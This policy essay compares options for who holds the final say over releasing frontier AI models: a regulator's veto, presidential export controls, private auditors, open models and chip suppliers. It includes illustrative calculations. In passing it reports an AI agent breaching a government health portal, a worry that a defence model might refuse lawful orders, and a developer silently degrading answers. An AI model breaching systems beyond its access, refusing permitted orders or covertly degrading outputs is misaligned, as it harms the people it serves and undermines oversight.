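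MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority worried a defence system relying on Claude might fail to act when needed. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

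The majority's worry is partly reasonable. An army shouldn't have to buy software that may refuse a lawful order in battle, and its decision to buy elsewhere doesn't determine what anyone else may use. But the two rulings also show that a determined official who fails under one statute can succeed under another that overlaps with it. Judge Lin's temporary order came within a month, so courts can act quickly when a company has a strong claim and enough money to sue.

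Pentagon officials wanted fewer restrictions on a model, and they could pressure its developer because the government is a large customer. Withholding a veto from a safety regulator does not prevent this kind of pressure.

### An order, an accord and a task force

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before the Fable letter. In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House promises not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses the defence of government computers. The order also asked agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. They had until 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing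 AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

Under Trump's AI executive order, developers could give the government access up to 30 days before a release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency would run classified tests. The order rules out using these measures to create mandatory licences, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

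After the Fable letter, developers had good reason to volunteer, because they had seen a rival lose its best product within hours. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. Volunteering under that threat could work much like licensing, except that no statute defines what a developer must do to pass. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

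The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee on AI. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally binding, so the companies keep the final say, though the government might act against one that broke its word.

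On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and the federal personnel office, and the group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's research, had publicly celebrated the September ruling against Anthropic.

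The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and the government's role. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* says the Force's charter calls for better responses to AI incidents under the government's existing powers. Clayton seems content with those powers. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he rejects a pause in development and says consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with the harm AI does.

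The Force appears to have issued no report or decision by early December. The executive order that Trump signed on the day of the Accord also changed little. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) explains that the order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The Force has no new legal powers, but it brings officials who control several existing powers into one group close to the president. That could make policy more consistent, but it could also make it easier to act against one company in several ways at once.

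### Would a statute replace this discretion or add to it?

War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, argues that Congress should create a body to evaluate frontier models and a narrow emergency power to act on its findings. Officials would have to give written reasons, keep restrictions proportionate to the danger, and lift them after a fixed time unless they could justify renewing them. This proposal is close to a bounded grant and differs from the Fable order in almost every respect.

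| Step | The Fable 5 order | A bounded grant |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a danger | Commerce relied on its own evaluation, which it did not publish | An evaluator has to confirm the danger |
| Giving reasons | A private letter without details | A written decision, with dangerous details removed |
| Choosing whom to restrict | Two models from one company | The same standard for every frontier developer |
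| Reviewing the decision | No court ruled before the order ended | A court has to rule by a deadline |
| Ending the restriction | When the department chose | On a fixed date, unless officials justify renewing it |

An official who wanted to punish a company would find the procedure in the first column much easier to use. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. That does not prove the motive was political, but hardly anything in the procedure would have revealed a political motive. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the government had.

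Just Security adds that if the government won't consider wider safety rules, one-off letters may be its only option. Officials who sincerely believe a model is dangerous will use whatever is available.

The opposing view is that a statute would add a new power while leaving the old ones in place. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that all software has flaws that need fixing, and asks whether the government now has a kill switch for whenever somebody finds one. A statute might give it one. The government had some reason to settle quickly because the Fable order's legality was doubtful, and a clear statutory power would remove that doubt. An official could then threaten a developer with a lawful veto and, if a court overturned it, send an export-control letter the same day.

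A legislature that clearly refuses a power can sometimes restrain a president who wants it. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents this power and declined. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman within two months, and several justices counted that refusal against him. Such a refusal would restrain a president less on AI exports, because Congress has already delegated broad authority over them.

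Congress could instead make the new procedure the only lawful way to stop a model on safety grounds. It did something similar in 1978 by making the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act part of the exclusive legal means of wiretapping for intelligence. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush had the National Security Agency listen to some international calls without the warrants the act required, and the public did not find out for four years. An exclusive procedure therefore doesn't guarantee that the government will follow it. It would still help with AI, because a company would know if the government had stopped its model, while people under secret surveillance usually don't know they are being watched.

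We can state the disagreement with a little arithmetic. Let *r* be the concentration risk from the government's existing powers, *v* the extra risk from the veto, and *s* the share of *r* that the statute removes by replacing or limiting those powers. The statute lowers the total risk from government if:

*sr* > *v*

With invented values of 10 for *r* and 3 for *v*, the statute has to remove more than 30% of the existing risk. A statute that leaves export controls and procurement unchanged might remove very little, and its critics would then be right about the government's side of the comparison. They would still have to account for how much the veto reduces the developers' power.

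### Does a veto hand the lead to China?

American officials who oppose new rules often point to China. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said in October. If a veto gave China's government the most capable AI, opponents of the veto would have a strong case, since Americans can't vote in China or challenge its government's decisions in an independent court. Whether a veto would do that depends on how large the American lead is and how much the veto would shrink it.

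The size of the lead depends on the test. At the end of September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its best open-weight model. That difference doesn't translate directly into a number of months. According to Anthropic, there was no lead on the task that alarmed the Commerce Department, because the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 wrote the same exploit code as Fable 5. However, that task was easy, and harder ones would separate the models more.

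How much a veto shrinks the American lead depends on what it delays. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and finish a new model every four months. If each model goes through a one-month review before release while the developer trains the next one, every product comes out a month late. The lead in products on sale falls from six months to five and stays there.

Blocking internal use of new models can shrink the American lead far more than blocking their release. If each new model depends on help from the last one, a one-month block means that every generation takes five months instead of four. American progress slows to four fifths of its former speed, and if China keeps its old pace, the lead disappears in 30 months. On the same assumptions, Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would eliminate it in 14 to 18 months. The actual loss would be smaller, because developers could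 keep working with older models while they waited. Still, the China argument is a stronger objection to the wait than to blocking only dangerous releases.

Distillation weakens the argument for releases. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of systematically querying its models to copy their abilities. If these developers rely on such copying, withholding a model also prevents them from copying it, so the lead over them shrinks by less than the length of the delay.

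China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, it has required many companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. But those rules are largely about political content, and they are weak evidence of whether China would slow its training runs if the United States did.

An agreement between the United States and China would reduce the disadvantages of any delay. After Trump met Xi Jinping, Axios reported on 25 September that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Four days later, Cybernews reports, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. The channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't commit either to wait for the other.

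Withholding the veto does not reliably protect the lead either. CEPA, a research organisation focused on US-European relations, says the Fable order angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. A foreign bank that could suddenly lose its AI supplier has a reason to choose another country's product. A published procedure with deadlines would give the bank less to fear, even if the procedure sometimes led to a refusal.

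### Does withholding make models easier to steal?

A foreign state could also take the lead by stealing a model's weights, which would give it the result of an enormous training run without doing the training. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and five levels of protection. They thought that no developer could yet reach the top level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

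A developer left to itself has a reason to spend too little on security, because it bears only part of the harm from a theft. As an invented example, suppose a security programme costs $500 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%. If a theft would cost the developer $4 billion in lost business, the programme saves it an average of $200 million a year, which is less than the programme costs. If the theft would also do $16 billion of harm to everyone else, the programme prevents an average of $1 billion of total harm a year, twice its cost. A power to require better security could therefore prevent thefts that competition would not.

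The power to block a release does not reduce the danger of theft, because the blocked model is still on the developer's servers. A thief who took it would have abilities that nobody else was allowed to use. The regulator would have to block the training run or set security standards to reduce this danger. Someone who worries mainly about theft therefore has a better argument for security standards than for the veto.

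A regulator could also make theft easier, since any embedded evaluator could be a spy. Public agencies can also fail to protect secrets. In 2015 the US government's personnel office revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 20 million people. If evaluators raised the yearly chance of theft in the example by two percentage points, the security programme would still lower it by three percentage points overall. Evaluators would add less risk if they examined the model on the developer's machines, because the agency would not need its own copy.

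Export controls are a clumsy substitute for security rules. The Biden administration added model weights to the list of controlled technology, and the Trump administration removed them in 2025. Rozenshtein warns that controlling access to the weights would shut out a developer's own foreign employees, including some of the researchers who could fix a dangerous model. Espionage is already a crime, but convicting a spy does not recover stolen weights.

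### Which governments are foreign?

For most of the world's people, both the United States government and the leading AI developers are foreign. The Fable order treated a Canadian programmer at an American startup, a hospital in France and a Chinese intelligence officer as the same kind of risk, and none of them could vote for the officials who issued it.

In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An Australian veto over sales might not have helped, because software running in one country can attack a website in another. OpenAI, an American company, held the power to decide how the agent was built and what it could reach. An American regulator could have inspected the company much more easily than an Australian one.

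So when Congress decides whether to create a safety power, it also decides how well Australians are protected, though they have no say. In Komesar's model, their access costs are nearly prohibitive, so they have to rely on an American group whose interests happen to match theirs. Legion was briefly such a group when it sued to get its own programmers working again, because a victory would also have restored access for foreigners everywhere.

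Foreign governments can close their markets, as the European Union now has the power to do, but a small country that does so mostly hurts its own businesses. Several governments have begun looking for suppliers that Washington cannot cut off. Lawfare reports that Sakana, a leading Japanese AI company, advertised its new model as free from the risk of export controls. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, told customers abroad that open-weight models would let them "control their fate".

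## Open models, private auditors and suppliers as holders

The most appealing argument for withholding the veto is that power would then spread to everyone. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or alter it without asking the developer. If the best models were open, Congress could deny regulators the veto without leaving the decision to a few companies. Baker's call to distribute AI widely reflects the same hope.

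### Howard's case for open models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made this argument early, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to Anderljung and colleagues, who had just discussed licences for frontier models.

Howard starts from the fact that people can misuse any general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore have to keep the public away from the models themselves and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The few people with full access will have a great advantage, which will grow as they use AI to build better AI. Everyone else who wants power will try to train a model, steal one, or get a job at a developer or on the licensing board. He thought such a board could become "the most powerful group in the world".

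He would rather regulate what people do with AI. Anyone who caused harm with a model would be liable for it, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. Developers would publish their models so that a huge number of experts could look for threats.

Howard was right that insiders have an advantage over customers, but withholding the veto does not require anyone to publish anything. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI kept the weights of their best models private without any regulator telling them to.

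He also expects defenders to do better than attackers if both have the same models. That is plausible for software flaws, where one repair can protect every user, but much less so for biological weapons, because one attacker could start an epidemic faster than thousands of defenders could make a vaccine. Such a disaster could also lead to the hasty grant of power that Higgs warns about in his history.

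Still, a veto would probably make open models rarer. A regulator might refuse publication more often than an ordinary sale, because a developer can't take back published weights and users can strip out the safeguards. Ball thinks the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweigh their added risks for now, but he admits this could change. The closer open models are to the frontier, the more power a refusal would keep from the public.

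### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average lag of about three months. In September 2026, Xiaomi's best open model was still well behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index.

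Such estimates measure the lag from the day a closed model is released, but its developer may have used it for months by then. Suppose a developer keeps a model to itself for four months, and an open model matches it three months after release. The public then gets the same ability seven months after the developer did. If that ability doubles every four months, the developer's newest model is about 3.4 times as capable as the best open one. Using only the published lag of three months would give a factor of 1.7.

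A short lag also weakens the veto. If a regulator blocks an American model and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one three months later, the block delays the danger by three months. That could be enough time to repair a lot of software. But officials have less power to abuse when their refusals lose their effect so quickly.

Open models depend on developers choosing to publish them. Xiaomi could keep its next model closed, and people who rely on its old one would then fall further behind every month.

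### Using a model and developing one

Baker's argument and Howard's are both easier to assess if we separate access to a model from power over its development.

| What a person has | What she can do without permission | What others still decide |
|---|---|---|
| An account with a developer | Very little | Which requests to answer, and whether to keep selling the model |
| A copy of the weights | Alter the model and run it on her own machines | Whether the publisher releases its next model |
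| The weights and rented computers | Alter the model | Whether the cloud company keeps serving her |
| Enough computing power for frontier training | Choose what to build | Whether suppliers sell her more chips |

Even running a large model takes expensive equipment. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up half a byte, needs 500 gigabytes of fast memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's older data-centre chips has 640. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, put the price of such a server at $200,000. A hospital could afford one, but most households would have to rent.

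The number of copies each holder can run also matters. If a developer has 100,000 such servers and a university has ten, publishing the weights gives both the same model, but the developer can run 10,000 times as many copies. That is a large advantage if it wants to speed up its research or plan a takeover.

Training is further out of reach. In 2023 Howard thought that training a model would cost about $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford. Three years later, Konwinski wrote in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the full cost of a new frontier model was billions of dollars. Howard also hoped that people around the world could train models together on gaming computers, but nobody is known to have trained a 2026 frontier model that way.

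Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously and does not want openness regardless of the consequences. But he objects to private companies deciding who may work on frontier AI. His example is Anthropic's policy of silently making some of Claude's answers worse when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. He thinks the worst part was that Anthropic assumed it was entitled to make this decision.

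Konwinski proposes a research commons, an open institution where scientists from many universities and companies would share frontier-scale computing. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He concedes that the commons would have a smaller budget than the largest developers, but he hopes that limited resources would lead its researchers to methods the developers had overlooked.

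Even a commons that never caught up would be useful, because people who don't work for the frontier companies would learn from it how frontier models work. Judges, legislators and journalists could consult these experts, but the experts would have no say over whether a developer used its best model in secret.

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* similarly expects a handful of companies to keep controlling AI development. It considers spreading control over use more promising. A medical licensing body can refuse to certify a practice that relies on an unsafe tool, an insurer can charge that practice more, and a hospital's purchasing officer can buy something else. Developers would then have to satisfy many bodies, which is harder than capturing one regulator. A reader of the essay replied that some professions would call AI unsafe merely to protect their jobs, much as Ball fears.

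These checks reach only what developers sell. For models they keep to themselves, somebody has to look inside the company.

### How Ball's private regulators would work

Ball wants private bodies to do this job under government supervision, with developers free to decline. His plan has five steps.

1. The legislature authorises a public body to license private regulators, as many as it sees fit.
2. Each private regulator publishes its own safety standards, and a developer that wants to take part chooses among them.
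3. The private regulator audits the developer periodically and certifies it if it meets the standards.
4. People can no longer sue a certified developer for harm that its customers do by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless or deceitful.
5. The public body reviews the private regulators and withdraws the licence of any that ignores violations.

Regulators would compete using different approaches, so a mistake by one would not bind the whole industry. Officials would have fewer favors to sell to a friendly company, because they would license regulators rather than models.

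The obvious danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a private regulator has *N* clients paying equal fees. If it fails a client, it loses that client. If it passes one that it should have failed, it keeps the fee but runs a chance *p* of exposure, which would cost it every client. Honesty then pays only if:

*pN* > 1

A regulator with all five frontier developers as clients would gain from being honest only if the chance of exposure, *p*, were above 20%. With a single client, it would break even by being honest even if exposure were certain. Ball's fifth step raises *p* only if the officials who review the regulators can recognise a bad audit.

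### What California and Illinois enacted

California's SB 813 was originally similar to Ball's design. The law firm Pillsbury described an early version that gave certified developers a strong defence against some civil claims. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), the bill came from Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), kept very little of that defence. It became law on 9 September 2026. By the start of 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations and procedures for removing the designation. Developers do not have to hire these auditors. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer can cite the audit but may still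 lose.

A companion law regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from 2029 auditors must join a public register before they can sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while they are working on the audit, whereas an earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward.

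The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further and requires any developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may bar it from copying or removing documents.

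The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published a proper safety framework and followed it. The developer writes this framework, so a cautious company that sets itself strict rules could get a worse report than a careless one with lax rules. The developer also decides what to remove from the report before the state and the public see it. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

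The audit rules don't require the auditor's approval for a release. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A model that earned $1 billion a month would bring in $3 million in a little over two hours.

The Illinois law covers internal use by requiring developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use themselves. But it defines catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and property damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a company could pass every audit while an executive quietly used a model to make the company impossible to challenge.

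Other legislatures are considering similar schemes. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license the auditors, and that Virginia is studying the idea.

A stock exchange could also impose audits. The Long-Term Stock Exchange has proposed rules that would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI safeguards, according to its announcement in Traders Magazine (*Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, 2026). An exchange's rules bind only the companies listed on it, and Anthropic is listed on the Nasdaq.

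### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single industry body in July 2026. He wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was probably only a few years away. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe as an industry-funded organisation that oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

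Fortune (2026) reports that leading developers would pay for the watchdog Demis Hassabis has proposed, and that its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The watchdog would decide which models count as frontier models and test them. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) reports that companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The Decoder reports that testing would later become mandatory.

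Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) said the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Hassabis wanted the regulator running by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have started work by early December.

FINRA is a private body, but most American brokerage firms have to belong to it, and it can fine them or expel them from the industry. A member it punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that the Constitution probably forbids a private body to use that much government power without supervision. A private body that could block AI models might therefore need a public agency above it, which would bring back the regulator that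 opponents of the veto want to avoid.

FINRA's history also shows why it matters who runs such a body. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to stop dealers from coordinating their prices, and made it give the public a majority on its board. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let the industry have the majority. If the SEC agrees, the public majority will have lasted about thirty years. An AI body funded by five companies could face pressure to give the industry control much sooner.

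### Mueller and Yoo's case for voluntary standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, use a method close to Komesar's to defend a looser arrangement. They cite Demsetz on the nirvana fallacy and compare private standards with government regulation as each works in practice. A standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as the shape of a USB-C plug or a procedure for managing security risks. Companies, academics and civil society groups usually write one together, and each company then decides whether to adopt it.

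They compare standards with regulation on four dimensions.

| Dimension | Advantage they claim for standards | Weakness they concede |
|---|---|---|
| Governance architecture | Rival standards can compete | Companies can ignore standards or choose the weakest |
| Stakeholder involvement | People who know the technology write them | Industry may capture the process, and others may find it hard to take part |
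| Agility | Writers can revise them quickly | Speed can cost legitimacy, and a standard can come too early |
| Scale | They cross borders easily | Governments compete over them |

They conclude that standards do better than regulation on all four, and that good design and government support can make the weaknesses manageable.

Supporters of private standards draw their best evidence from the internet and mobile phones, where such standards have plainly worked. But those standards mostly help products work together, so their success is weak evidence that private safety standards would work too. A phone maker that invents its own plug loses customers, so it has good reason to adopt the common one without being forced. A safety standard that delays each model by a month gives a company the opposite incentive, because ignoring the standard gains it a month on rivals that comply.

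Mueller and Yoo also acknowledge that a full comparison would include every possible arrangement, while they mostly compare standards with traditional regulation. The missing alternative, leaving the decision to the developer, matters here because a developer that ignores a voluntary standard keeps the final say. If good design can protect standards from capture, it might also protect an agency, so the comparison should give both the same benefit of the doubt.

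The case for private auditors is stronger if they work with legislatures. A legislature could require developers to meet a private standard and leave experts to update it. Whoever wrote the standard would then have some of the regulator's power, and the public would need a way to object to the standard.

### Who pays, who can dismiss, who can object

An auditor without a veto scores well on the five questions about concentration risk merely because it lacks the power to do much harm.

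| Question | Auditor under the Illinois law | Compulsory body modelled on FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | It cannot stop a release, so the developer can still act alone | Its staff and board must agree to a refusal |
| Contest | Outsiders see only a report that the developer has edited | Developers can appeal to a public agency and a court, but outsiders may not be able to |
| Exit | The developer can hire someone else next year | A developer would have to leave the American market |
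| Harm | A false assurance lets a dangerous practice continue | Large companies could use it against small ones |
| Reversal | A later audit can correct the report, perhaps too late | The agency or a court can overturn a decision |

In Illinois, the developer pays the auditor and can replace it. In Ball's plan, the developer chooses among private regulators, which gives it much the same power. The industry would also fund Hassabis's body, though no single company could dismiss it. The public has the weakest position in all three arrangements. A member of the public who thinks an auditor was too lenient has no way to appeal, and would seldom have the evidence to support an appeal.

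Critics such as Hot Air and Karpf add that evaluators and developers come from the same small group of people. Karpf worries about evaluators moving to the companies they inspect, and California made this concern more serious by dropping the 12-month employment ban. Fathom's part in SB 813 suggests that few people write the rules too, though legislators removed the legal shield that had been the main attraction for developers.

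One defense of private auditors is that nobody else has the expertise. Another is that some evaluators have been willing to embarrass developers, as METR did with its report on the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI had given METR access, and a company with worse secrets might refuse.

Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows that concern for reputation doesn't always keep auditors honest. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to give up this client to protect its reputation. But the Houston partners who worked on Enron's accounts depended on Enron much more.

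How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less.

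The experiment changed several things at once, and smoke is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. It still suggests that Illinois has addressed only part of the problem. The state forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but lets the developer choose the auditor. It could instead collect the fee and assign the auditor itself, if there were enough qualified auditors.

### Chip makers and cloud companies

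Auditors have little power to stop a developer, but suppliers of computing power have a great deal. Open models don't change this, because everyone who runs them also needs chips.

*An Antimonopoly Approach* describes how few companies supply those chips. Nvidia designed between 80 and 95% of the graphics processors used for AI. TSMC in Taiwan manufactured them, and only Samsung made anything similar. Only ASML, a Dutch company, made the machines needed for the smallest chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing. These figures are a few years old, and Google also designs its own chips. But an 80% share alone adds 6,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, nearly three times the total for the five developers in the earlier example.

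A cloud company can use this power quickly. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon gave the social network Parler little more than a day's notice before shutting off its servers. Amazon said Parler had failed to remove violent threats. Parler sued, but a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was back online with another host about a month later.

Amazon may well have been right. Suppliers can also restrain governments. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In both cases, executives applied their company's terms of service without prior review by a public agency, and a customer who disagreed could only sue over the contract or find another supplier.

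A frontier developer would find it harder to change hosts than Parler did, because few hosts have enough spare chips for a frontier training run. Amazon could force Anthropic to look for a new host, since Amazon is both Anthropic's largest investor and its main supplier of computing. An outright refusal is unlikely because Amazon would lose a great deal of money. It would lose much less by quietly warning Anthropic that the next batch of chips might arrive late.

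Nvidia has a commercial interest in keeping many developers in business so that it doesn't depend on one or two buyers. Google's position is more awkward because it sells computing power to companies whose models compete with its own. Neither company has to explain to the public which customers it supplies first.

Granting a regulator the veto would leave this power in place, so the power belongs in both *G* and *W*. *An Antimonopoly Approach* suggests other remedies, such as requiring suppliers to serve customers without discrimination, separating cloud companies from their AI businesses, or offering public computing power as an alternative. The first would require an official to decide whether a supplier had discriminated. A legislature that refused to create any new regulatory power would have to rely on antitrust suits, which would take years, according to the article.

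## A worked comparison and how such comparisons go wrong

Congress has at least three options for the power to block a frontier model's release: withhold it, grant it broadly, or grant it within bounds. A broad grant would let a regulator refuse any model it considered an unacceptable risk, under a procedure it wrote itself. A bounded grant would name the dangers that justify a refusal and add published reasons, court review and an expiry date.

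Amodei's proposals fall between the two kinds of grant. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) lists four dangers covered by his June 2026 version: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic warned in its framework against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power", and The Decoder reports that it wanted a review, at least yearly, of which developers the rules cover. In November Amodei also proposed letting the agency set its own thresholds, which brings the plan closer to a broad grant.

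### Three options and four holders

Every figure in this comparison is invented, so the totals are not evidence about which option is safest. The comparison shows how the estimates combine and which ones affect the totals most.

Each holder's loss is the chance that it would abuse the final say, multiplied by the severity of the abuse. Severity runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is permanent rule by someone nobody can remove. Of the five questions about concentration risk, the ones about cooperation, contest and exit mostly help estimate the chance of abuse, and the ones about harm and reversal help estimate its severity.

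A holder's share is the chance that its decision would stand in a dispute over a release. An option's expected loss is the sum, over all holders, of share × chance of abuse × severity. In the table, "president" means the executive branch using powers such as export controls instead of a safety law.

| Holder | Chance of abuse | Severity | Loss | Share if withheld | Share under a broad grant | Share under a bounded grant |
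|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, broad grant | 12% | 60 | 7.2 | – | 70% | – |
| Regulator, bounded grant | 5% | 40 | 2 | – | – | 60% |
| Frontier developer | 10% | 50 | 5 | 65% | 15% | 25% |
| President | 15% | 70 | 10.5 | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Foreign state | 20% | 60 | 12 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| **Expected loss** | | | | **7.08** | **7.44** | **4.10** |

For withholding, the sum is:

0.65 × 5 + 0.25 × 10.5 + 0.10 × 12 = 3.25 + 2.625 + 1.2 = 7.075, or about 7.08

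Under either grant, the developer still decides some releases because the regulator sometimes overlooks a danger or misses a deadline. The president's share falls if, as assumed here, officials improvise less often when they have a lawful procedure. The foreign state's share halves only if the same law makes developers protect their model weights better, since a veto alone does nothing to stop theft.

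The bounded grant does best here because it gives most of the decisions to the holder with the smallest loss. The gap between the other two options is too small to matter. If the chance that a broad regulator abuses its power were 11% instead of 12%, the broad grant would score 7.02 and narrowly beat withholding.

The example is simpler than a real comparison should be. It leaves out courts acting alone, suppliers, auditors and people with copies of open models. It also gives the developer the same loss under every option, although a developer that expects inspectors might behave better in the cases it still decides.

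### Where the answer flips

The bounded regulator's loss of 2 assumes that its limits hold. Let *q* be the chance that they fail, and suppose the regulator's loss then rises to 15. This is worse than the 7.2 for a broad grant because limits are most likely to fail in an emergency, when other checks are weak too. The regulator's expected loss becomes 2 + 13*q*, and the total for the bounded grant is:

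0.6 × (2 + 13*q*) + 2.9 = 4.1 + 7.8*q*

Withholding wins once this exceeds 7.075, which happens when *q* passes 38%.

The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous the developer is. If the loss assigned to the developer is 1 instead of 5, withholding scores 4.475 and the bounded grant scores 3.1 + 7.8*q*, so withholding is better once *q* exceeds 18%. Two people who both put *q* at 25% and disagree only about the developer can both reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

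The statute might also fail to replace the president's existing powers and, as critics complain, only add another power to those the government already has. If the president still settled 25% of disputes under a bounded grant and the regulator settled only 45%, the total would rise from 4.10 to 5.38, and withholding would be the better option once *q* passed 29%.

The China argument requires a larger change in the shares before it favors withholding. Suppose the limits hold, but the veto slows American developers so much that a foreign state's share rises at the regulator's expense. Withholding is better only if the foreign state's share rises from 5% to more than 35%.

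### Evidence for each estimate

| Estimate | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Bounded regulator's loss | Whether it treats similar models from friendly and unfriendly companies alike, and how often courts overturn its refusals |
| Broad regulator's loss | The same record for agencies with vague statutes, compared with agencies with narrow ones |
| Developer's loss | Whether a leader pulls away from its rivals while it keeps its best model in-house, and whether its board can stop it |
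| President's loss | Whether improvised orders follow the danger or the company's politics, and how quickly courts stop unlawful ones |
| Foreign state's loss | How it uses the AI it already has, and how soon others could catch up if it took the lead |
| Each holder's share | A list of disputed releases, with who settled each one |
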